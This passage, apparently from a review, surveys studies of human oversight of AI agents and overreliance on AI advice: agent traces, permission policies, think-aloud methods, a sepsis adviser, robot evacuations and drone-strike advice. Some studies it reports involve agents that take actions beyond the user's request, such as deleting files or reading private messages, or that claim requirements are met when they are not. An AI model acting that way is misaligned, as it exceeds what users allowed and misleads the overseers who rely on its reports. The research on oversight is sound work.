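For the third study, the researchers improved the agent's trace, meaning the record of its steps that users see. The new display listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence in its screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

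The answers came from real runs of the agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5, but the researchers wrote the lists and links by hand, so they call it a Wizard-of-Oz study. This is an attractive compromise because the researchers simulated a display that did not yet exist, while the errors still came from the agent.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
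| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Participants made two more correct judgements with the new display because they rejected fewer correct answers. They accepted exactly as many wrong answers as with the old display, so overreliance did not change, which the accuracy figures don't show. People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display.

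With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence barely excludes it. A larger study could find that the new display improves accuracy, but this one gives designers no reason to assume so, even though participants liked having the requirements and assumptions set out for them.

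The green ticks on the new display may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers ticked every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was wrong. Everyday users might miss more errors than these participants did. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they would not go to such trouble in ordinary life.

### Stepping in and giving permission

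An interrupt button helps only if the user recognises when to press it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four oversight strategies in a study of 48 people supervising agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved.

The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve users' ability to stop a visible one as much. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and users' trust in the agent depended on the context as well as the strategy.

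These results support the participants in Cheng's study who wanted to see a plan first, and the one who doubted the interrupt button. Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need the user's judgement. It was easy to recognise a problem when the wizard's agent went round in a loop, but a user has much less reason to step in when a real agent confidently fills in the wrong date.

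*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is a more direct test of the wish to confirm risky actions, although its agent was scripted. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model referred to them. The third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

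People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, or 81%, which largely matches what Cheng's participants said they wanted. But when the assistant asked, they approved 133 of the 199 requests that went beyond the task, or 67%. Of the 29 people who saw a request to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 17 approved it. People who had to approve every action approved 96 of 238 excessive requests, or 40%. All three groups reported a high level of control.

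Some of these approvals were sensible. All 31 people in the rule-setting group who received the request let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts this as overreach because the task did not include it, but many users would be grateful for it. The participants also had no real money or files at stake. The approvals of 17 out of 23 requests to read private messages are harder to explain away.

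The difference between 67% and 40% also warrants some caution, because people in the rule-setting group saw a request only if their own rules called for one, and Yan recruited some of that group later than the rest. Still, the results don't support the idea that choosing to be asked makes people more careful when they answer. Perhaps people who set a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk.

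Outside experiments, some users turn off requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on a mode that approves every action automatically. In 31 reports, some of which were among those 80, requests for approval displayed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative requests push people towards always allowing actions. The reports show that a confirmation feature can be present but fail to protect users' files, though they can't show how many people use automatic approval without trouble.

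People's expectations about errors also seem to depend on their experience. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who thought a type of failure was plausible but had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than participants who had experienced it did. This may be partly because people only know about the failures they noticed. The difference is a reason not to rely on people's predictions of which errors they would catch, especially when they have only seen an agent in a demonstration.

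### Using these studies to design an assistant

Wizard-of-Oz studies like these two are useful for finding out what a designer should build and test. Some of Gu's participants noticed that the assistant responded to comments in their code, so they began writing comments to ask for help. The researchers had not told them this would work, and a questionnaire would probably not have revealed it. Cheng's participants disagreed about when they wanted to see a plan, which is a good reason not to give every user the same setting. Neither finding depends on how accurate the simulated system was.

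The studies provide much weaker grounds for choosing between designs. Cheng and colleagues decline to recommend specific features and suggest that others test them in controlled experiments. That seems right, since Magentic-UI users had many of the controls that Cheng's participants wanted and still missed consequential errors. A designer who adds a confirmation step should count how often users refuse harmful actions, because users may feel in control even when they refuse few of them.

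A wizard could help produce such counts. The experimenter would give every participant the same hidden errors and, before asking any questions, record who noticed them. Participants would also need a second task, and an agent slow enough that they would want to work on that task while waiting. Researchers would learn far more about overreliance from a study of this kind than from interviews, with little extra effort.

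The errors would still come from the experimenter's idea of how an agent fails. Someone writing a script might think of wrong dates but not of an agent that fails to find a youth price and estimates one without saying so. Designers can avoid guessing by recording real runs, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did, but only if the agent already exists. Otherwise, it would be wise to test several quite different kinds of error.

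## What supervisors say while they check an AI system's work

Think-aloud recordings can help researchers distinguish a supervisor who checked the work but missed an error from one who never checked, although what people say does not fully reflect what they think.

### Voicing thoughts without explaining them

Psychologists long distrusted this kind of evidence because it resembled introspection, in which trained observers described the workings of their own minds. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that speech can be good evidence about thinking if researchers have a theory of how people produce it.

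Ericsson and Simon theorize that people can directly report only what they are attending to or have just attended to. Short-term memory holds this information, but only a few items at a time. They distinguish three levels of report by how much work a person has to do before speaking. At Level 1, the person voices thoughts that are already in words, such as the numbers in a sum. At Level 2, they put an image or another wordless thought into words, which may slow them down but should not change what they think about. At Level 3, they have to select, infer or explain, so they attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

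A person who mutters "source is from 2019" while checking an AI system's answer is probably speaking at Level 1 or 2. If an experimenter then asks why the date matters, the reply will be at Level 3, unless the person was already thinking about the reason.

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend instructions and practice that keep participants away from explanation. A careful session runs roughly like this:

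1. The experimenter asks the participant to concentrate on the task and voice whatever comes to mind, without explaining it to anyone.
2. The participant practises on something simple, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in their head. Useful speech at this point consists of fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four".
3. The participant does the real task while the experimenter records it. If the participant falls silent, the experimenter says little more than "keep talking".
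4. The researchers transcribe the recording and divide it into short segments.
5. Two people independently give each segment a code from a shared list, then compare their results.

Even a good recording of what supervisors say misses some of their thinking. People cannot report highly practised steps because those steps leave nothing in short-term memory, so an experienced pharmacist who spots a wrong dose at a glance may say only "no". Silence is therefore weak evidence that someone did not check.

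Researchers can also collect a retrospective report after the task is over. This doesn't disturb the task, and people may still remember much of what they thought if the task was short. After a long session, they confuse similar cases. General questions such as "How did you check the AI's answers?" are even riskier, because a person can describe how one ought to check without recalling a single case.

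Leading questions cause a related problem. A participant who is asked "Did you look at the source?" can infer that the experimenter expected them to look, and can easily say yes even if they didn't. An unprompted "source says 2019, not 2021" is much stronger evidence, because the participant could hardly have said it without looking.

### Coding a transcript

Suppose an AI system reports that a firm's average delivery time fell 12%, from 50 hours in one year to 44 in the next. The firm has no figure for March of the second year, and the system counted it as zero. The other 11 months average 48 hours, so the real drop is 4%. The table shows an invented transcript of someone checking this answer.

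| What the participant says | Code |
|---|---|
| "Fifty, forty-four... six over fifty... twelve, yeah." | Checks the arithmetic |
| "Months... twelve rows, okay." | Checks that the data are complete |
| "March, zero. Huh." | Notices the problem |
| "Maybe they were shut." | Explains it away without checking |
| "And the line goes down." | Relies on appearance |
| "Yep, fine." | Accepts the answer |

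Judged by the decision alone, this would count as overreliance. The transcript shows that the person opened the data and saw the evidence, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A general reminder to check the data would not have helped them, but a warning about months with no deliveries might have. If the experimenter had asked afterwards why they accepted the answer, they might have said truthfully that they had checked the figures and the sums were right, without mentioning March.

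Two coders could reasonably disagree about whether "twelve rows, okay" is a real check. Researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80% of segments and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

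### Intensive-care clinicians and a sepsis adviser

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Clinicians treat septic patients' low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about how much of each to give and when. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making these decisions with advice from an AI system. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors in the unit.

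The researchers used a working model rather than a wizard or a script. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, a well-known model, from the hospital records of 18,143 patients. It assigns a patient's condition to one of 750 states, then recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses has the best estimated effect on survival. Nobody had tested whether following its recommendations saves lives.

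Each clinician treated four patients from real records. They decided about the first without advice. For the second they saw a written recommendation, and for the third they also saw a chart of the measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, a different chart ranked five treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each. The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the model disagreed with clinicians' most common choice.

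Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. Explanations made them rate the AI as more useful but had no clear effect on how often they agreed with it. Based on these figures alone, the AI might seem to have made little difference.

The transcripts suggest that it made more. Two researchers coded them with a list of 23 behaviours, and the team sorted the clinicians into four groups. The last column below combines the counts that Sivaraman and colleagues give for each group.

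| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did | Decisions the AI visibly influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time | 0 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice completely or set it aside | 3 of 9 |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time | 6 of 6 |

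By this count the AI influenced 27 of 72 decisions, or 38%, but often only in part. In 14 of their 36 decisions, the negotiators accepted the advice on fluids or on vasopressors but not on both. One negotiator did not object to the small vasopressor dose the AI recommended, but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A score that counted only complete agreement would not distinguish this clinician from one who thought the drug was a mistake.

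The AI's advice may also have led clinicians away from their usual practice without leading them to fully adopt its recommendation. Their decisions matched the majority choice of the senior doctors 63% of the time without the AI and 50% with it. Only six of the 36 advised decisions that departed from the majority choice fully matched the AI's recommendation. The study was too small to establish this effect statistically. One doctor in the "ignore" group said that the advice "made me question more than I would've", though it did not change the decision.

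The clinicians' reasons for rejecting advice were useful. The AI recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours for one patient, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The dose was so small because the model's dose categories were based on how often each amount appeared in the records, a problem a developer could fix. Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further, for instance with an ultrasound scan. In a hospital, a doctor who disagreed with the AI might therefore go and examine the patient, which a study based on records cannot reproduce.

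Each clinician made only three decisions with advice, which is too few to treat the four patterns as fixed types of people. Someone who ignored the advice all three times might have followed it a fourth time. The patterns did not seem to correlate with seniority, and both clinicians in the "trust" group were attending physicians. The study also cannot measure overreliance, because nobody knows which treatment was right for these patients.

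### Whether speaking changes the checking

Having to talk may make a supervisor check more carefully. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* by pooling 94 comparisons between people who spoke during a task and people who did it silently, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (r = −.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Speaking of any kind tended to slow people down.

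This supports Ericsson and Simon's distinction, although Ericsson co-wrote both works. The wording of the instructions therefore matters a great deal in a study of oversight. If an experimenter asks people to justify each approval, they will probably catch more errors than they would in ordinary work, and the study will understate overreliance.

Many of the remarks Sivaraman and colleagues quote sound like explanations. One clinician rejected a dose of fluid "because I think that this patient might be losing a lot of fluid". People who had practised thinking aloud on mental arithmetic would be more likely to say "losing fluid... no". Perhaps clinicians who routinely discuss cases with colleagues explain their thinking whatever the instructions are. The study had no silent group, so we can't tell whether talking affected the clinicians' decisions.

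Thinking aloud also takes extra time, and a supervisor who must approve dozens of actions an hour has little to spare. A think-aloud session with no deadline will not show what supervisors skip when they hurry.

### Whether people know their own reasons

The other objection is that people may not know why they accepted or rejected advice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it mattered when the experimenters asked.

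Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many did not notice and explained why they had chosen it. The researchers found few differences between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices.

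Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the participants had to guess because the experimenters asked about something the participants had never paid attention to. A shopper who never thought about an item's position has no memory of it to report. That seems right, but it only justifies trusting reports of what people noticed. A think-aloud recording will also miss any influence that the speaker did not notice.

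The sepsis study has this weakness. The researchers counted 45 decisions as uninfluenced by the AI because nothing in the transcripts showed an influence. But a recommended dose could still have made a larger or smaller one seem more reasonable without the clinician realising it. Transcripts are better evidence of what people looked at than of what influenced them, so researchers can detect this kind of influence only by comparing decisions made with and without the advice.

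### What developers say about their own oversight

Interviews rely even more on memory and inference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports 2025 interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise AI agents that write software. The developers described setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result.

Supervisors rarely watched the agent in real time. Most did not read its reasoning, and those who looked at it usually skimmed. When reviewing the work, many relied on the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One supervisor claimed to "read every single line" of code meant for a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

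The developers' admissions of lapses are easier to believe than their claims of diligence, since people have little reason to invent lapses. But 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and heavy users at a large technology firm may supervise differently from other people. Researchers would need to know where the errors were to count how many the developers missed.

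### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

*Looks Fine to Me* combined the two approaches. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom knew that they were checking too little. One student thought this was more of a discipline problem. Others noticed only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. One said that when they were very busy, they might not realise how little attention they were paying.

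The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three, with an AI agent to write the code. In each round, the agent delivered one correct solution, one that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the task's requirements (a silent defect), and one that failed the checks and came with a comment revealing the problem (a visible failure). The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

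Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. Rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people.

Participants did not usually miss defects because they did nothing. The researchers coded their messages and tests, and traced how far each attempt got:

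| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop was from cases where participants did something extra to cases where they examined a relevant risk. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not. In five cases, participants had evidence of a defect in front of them but did not understand it, like the invented participant who saw the zero for March.

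Most people who missed a defect felt sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, participants' average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, a difference that would help a manager very little in deciding which code to inspect again.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect may make people feel thorough. The ratings were not a good way to compare programmers with each other.

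Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice or suspicion may explain some of the improvement. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers rarely get feedback on their mistakes this quickly.

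A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect needs a larger test. If the effect holds up, people who supervise a very reliable agent will seldom be at their most careful, because they will seldom see it fail.

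The study did not ask participants to think aloud. Participants spent about 62% of the task without typing on defects they fixed, compared with 43% on defects they missed. They may have been reading or working out what could go wrong. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably separate successful checks from failed ones. Thinking aloud might have shown what participants were doing in those pauses, but it could also have made them more careful than usual.

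### The wizard who overhears

Combining think-aloud with a hidden wizard creates a problem that neither method has alone, because participants tell the wizard what they are thinking and the wizard can use it to give the simulated AI an advantage. Similarly, Ericsson and Simon point out that a chess player who thought aloud during a match would give the opponent an advantage.

*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* shows how large that advantage could be. Twenty mechanical designers thought aloud while they used AI design software to create an engine bracket. Five worked without a support agent, and fifteen had help from a voice agent simulated by wizards, who listened to them and watched their screens. The researcher who played the agent in ten of the sessions followed guidelines to pay special attention to hesitation and hedging.

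The supported group's designs scored 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. Everyone thought aloud, so speaking alone can't explain the difference. But we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the agent's questions and how much came from a person hearing exactly when a designer was unsure, which software limited to the screen could only estimate.

The researchers disclosed this, listing access to the designers' speech among the simulated agent's abilities. Software can now transcribe speech as people work, so a real agent could have the same ability. It is less certain that users would keep talking. Some participants said a voice agent would be impractical in a shared office, and few people narrate their work without being asked.

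The agent's replies also changed what the designers said. One version of the agent only asked questions, and the designers stopped thinking aloud to listen to all 118 of them. They answered about half immediately. From then on, part of the recording was a conversation that included the explanations Ericsson and Simon's instructions are meant to prevent. One designer became more convinced that a faulty setup was right after being asked to explain it.

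Another designer had set up the forces on the bracket correctly. The agent asked what would happen if the forces were wrong, and the designer changed them for the worse. A count of accepted errors would not include this case, because the agent had given no false advice. The designer seems to have assumed that the agent would ask only if it had found a mistake. A wizard who responds to spoken doubts may encourage that assumption by making the agent appear to know more about the work than it does.

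Researchers can avoid much of this by keeping the wizard from hearing the participant. A second researcher can record the participant's speech for later analysis, while the wizard sees only what the planned system would see. If the planned system is supposed to listen, researchers could add a group that isn't asked to think aloud, so that the wizard hears only what people say unprompted.

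## Robots that give bad directions and random advice

The hidden wizards in the earlier cases mostly tried to help. Other researchers have made a robot or an AI adviser perform badly on purpose and counted how many people followed it anyway. A high count may reflect excessive trust, but people may also comply because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they know little themselves and following the advice is reasonable.

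### A staged fire alarm

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people each followed a robot, marked "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a meeting room. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers had told participants that they would read an article, answer questions about it and help test how well the robot guided people to a room, but had not mentioned an emergency.

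The robot went straight to the meeting room for half of the participants, but for the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot's directions, although they had come in by another doorway, which had exit signs.

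A hidden researcher controlled the robot in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), making it a Wizard-of-Oz study. The wizard only had to steer and point, so it was much easier to treat participants alike than in the studies of data analysts and web agents.

Despite the paper's title, the main experiment is weak evidence of overreliance. The robot pointed towards a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway participants had come in through, so going the other way was sensible whatever they thought of the robot. The result is still surprising, because people in emergencies tend to leave by the door they entered, as Wagner, one of the researchers, points out in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*.

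Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment can't show whether its earlier failure made any difference. Only 13 people had seen it fail, and 13 out of 13 is statistically compatible with a true rate of following as low as about 75%.

The researchers then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, using 16 more volunteers. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it in the emergency. Another version, with five people, used an immobilised robot. In a third, with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way. Most of the six did not leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the dark room.

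That last test is the closest the study came to measuring overreliance, but it had only six participants. "Most" of them could mean four, and anyone who stood still would also count as not leaving. Some participants questioned the robot when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and Robinette and colleagues found no other way to stop people following it.

### What the participants may have been thinking

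According to Wagner's slides, participants afterwards gave the emergency low scores for realism but were noticeably confused. Few reported noticing the exit sign, most reported focusing on the robot, and they said they trusted it. Their answer about trust is weak evidence, since people who have just followed a robot may explain their behaviour by saying they trusted it.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Alternatively, they wrote, participants may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) gave a more specific version of the last explanation, suggesting that the robot stood in for the person who had told participants to follow it.

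The low realism scores fit this explanation well. Someone who suspects the fire is fake has little reason to work out the safest exit, and may reasonably assume that the robot is pointing to the next part of the study. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes another study in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment.

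But obedience to an experimenter can't explain every such result. Wagner describes a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students did not know they were in an experiment and had recently received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. Fifteen students said afterwards that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Politeness may have played a part.

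People followed a robot at a similar rate in a later staged alarm. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), 12 of 14 people followed a remotely operated robot to an unfamiliar exit that was farther away. The robot had guided them properly beforehand, so the study supports the finding that people follow robots in staged emergencies but doesn't test whether they would follow a robot they had seen fail.

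### The same failure on a screen

The same group had already run similar tests online. In the closest one, most people stopped following a robot that had guided them badly. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), participants moved through a virtual office on their own computers. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. They then read that a fire alarm had gone off and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds to choose between the robot's exit, a marked exit about as far away, and the main entrance.

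Of the people the robot had guided directly, 71% followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% of those who had taken the detour. Most people who did not follow it went to the nearby marked exit.

If, during the emergency, the robot apologised or promised to do better, people followed it about as often as a robot that had made no mistake. The same words straight after the detour had no significant effect. Telling people "This exit is closer" also worked, although the exit was not closer.

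Robinette, Howard and Wagner had also compared two kinds of stakes in an experiment they published later as *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). Participants went through two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. In one version, 106 people could earn a bonus of up to $1 by getting out quickly. In the other, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency, and participants "survived" only if they got out within a minute.

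In the bonus version, 42 of the 60 people who had used a failed robot chose it again, although only 24 said they trusted it. In the emergency version, about half chose not to use it again, and participants' choices matched their stated trust much more closely. But 13 of those who did choose it again gave curiosity as a reason, and few people would follow a bad guide out of curiosity in a real fire.

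The table compares these results with those from the staged alarm and from a later virtual experiment that Wagner (2021) describes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*.

| Setting | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze, cash bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Virtual maze, emergency | 97% | About 50% |
| Virtual office, 2015 | 71% | 24% |
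| Virtual office, 2021 | 75% | 60% |
| Real building with smoke, 2016 | 100% (13 people) | 100% (13 people) |

### Why the screen and the building disagree

Higher stakes alone can't explain the difference. In the maze experiments, people were more likely to abandon a failed robot when the story put their lives at risk. If the smoke had made the danger feel even greater, we would expect more people to abandon the robot in the real building, but nobody did.

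Physical danger may affect people differently from danger in a story. Wagner argues that real emergencies trigger fight-or-flight responses that strongly affect decisions, and that a person sitting safely at home will not have these responses. A frightened person might follow the most conspicuous guide without thinking about its record. But the participants in the real building did not find the emergency very realistic, so probably few of them were frightened enough to do this.

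The instructions also differed, which could matter more. In the 2015 virtual office, participants read that they could take any path they liked and that their payment did not depend on it, so they had little reason to worry that they had to follow the robot to finish the study. The researchers couldn't say anything similar in the real building without giving away the alarm. Just before the virtual emergency, they also asked participants whether the robot had guided them well, which would have reminded them of the detour.

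The other options were also easier to see on screen. The virtual office clearly showed a marked exit, whereas few people in the real building noticed a sign. In the 2021 virtual experiment, 60% of participants followed a robot that had made a mistake, but under 12% did when they also saw a crowd running the other way. Participants in the real building had no crowd to follow, so the robot was the only obvious source of directions.

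Robinette, Howard and Wagner accept that it is hard to know which setting is closer to a real emergency. Wagner reports that the group's attempts to confirm its virtual findings in physical experiments have had "mixed results". The figures in the table are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many people would follow a faulty robot in a fire. They do show that a robot's record can matter a great deal in one version of a task and apparently not at all in another.

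A better test in a real building would have the robot point away from a clearly visible exit, after telling participants that they could stop following it at any time. If most people still followed it, excessive trust would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Random advice about drone strikes

Robinette's participants knew that the robot had failed, but participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) never learned whether the advice they took was right. The first of its two experiments tested 135 students in a laboratory, and the second tested 423 adults online.

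Participants controlled a simulated drone that visited 12 places. At each one:

1. They saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked it as containing enemies or civilians.
2. One photograph came back without its symbol. They had to remember which symbol it had carried, and say how confident they were.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed with them.
4. They answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

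The robot disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right. Software chose its remarks, with no hidden human operator, so this is a study of scripted advice. When it introduced itself, the robot said it was programmed to process this kind of image but could make mistakes, and it stressed that the decision was up to the participant. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike leaves.

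| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's own account, *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), states that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds. But the study's percentages are shares of decisions. One person could give way every time and another never, so the percentages do not show how many people were easily swayed.

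The figures imply that participants gave up roughly 53% of their right answers in the laboratory and 70% online when the robot disagreed. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, the share was 28%. But the tasks are very different. A person judging a review can reread it, and a doctor given deliberately wrong advice can usually check the scan again. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second.

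A humanlike body apparently did not make a robot more influential, though conversation may have helped a little. In the laboratory, some participants sat near a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw it projected on a screen, with no detectable difference in how often they reversed their answers. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine with no human features did, and 65.1% when a machine gave its verdicts only as text.

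### Was it reasonable to change one's mind?

Someone who disagrees with an adviser about a yes-or-no question should switch if the adviser is more likely to be right. Suppose that a person is right with probability p and the robot with probability r, and that their errors are unrelated. Then

P(robot is right | they disagree) = r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

For a person who is right 65% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, the chance that the robot is right when the two disagree is 0.28/0.41, or 68%, so switching to the robot's answer is the better bet. Online participants did believe that the robot was better at the task. On average, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

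Holbrook and colleagues seem to ask too much when they suggest that people might have been expected to notice that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have agreed with this person in about seven of the 12 trials, and the random robot agreed in six. With so few trials, nobody could tell the two apart without knowing the right answers.

So the participants' mistake, if they made one, was to believe that the robot was good at the task before seeing any evidence of it. But they had some reason to believe it, because the researchers had introduced the robot as a partner that would help them, and most people would assume that researchers would not supply a useless one. A warning that the robot could make mistakes is also very different from a warning that its advice was no better than a coin toss. The experiment shows that people will adopt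 an adviser's answer on little more than an introduction, at least when they are unsure and cannot check. It does not show how they would treat an adviser whose errors they could discover.

Obedience seems a less likely explanation here than in the staged fire, because online participants had no experimenter in the room, yet deferred to the robot more often than the students did. Holbrook and colleagues also found that people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, and concluded that belief in its competence was at least part of the reason. But participants gave the ratings after the task, which weakens this evidence. Someone who had deferred to the robot might well call it intelligent to justify doing so.

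Participants said they took the task seriously, and they were less willing to change an answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse. But no lives were at stake, and the task did not resemble how armed forces identify targets, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. Soldiers with training and time to look again might rely on such advice much less.

### Recorded answers to moral dilemmas

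Moral questions give people less reason to defer, because an AI system has no obvious advantage in answering them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* gave 165 people 18 dilemmas of the "trolley problem" kind, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without any outside influence. The other three groups, of about 41 people each, first heard answers from one of these sources:

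- six people on a video call, all secretly working for the researchers, most of whom answered before the participant
- a supposed AI system that gave only its answer
- the same supposed system giving its answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning

In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right. The paper reports that the AI with reasons influenced participants about as much as the human majority did, and significantly more than the AI without reasons. But with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the human majority and the AI with reasons.

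It is also hard to tell how much participants conformed. The paper measures the distance between their answers and a set of "predicted" answers, and treats a smaller distance as more conformity. But it also states that the predicted answers came from the control group, whose views the scripted answers were meant to contradict. If so, a smaller distance would mean less conformity.

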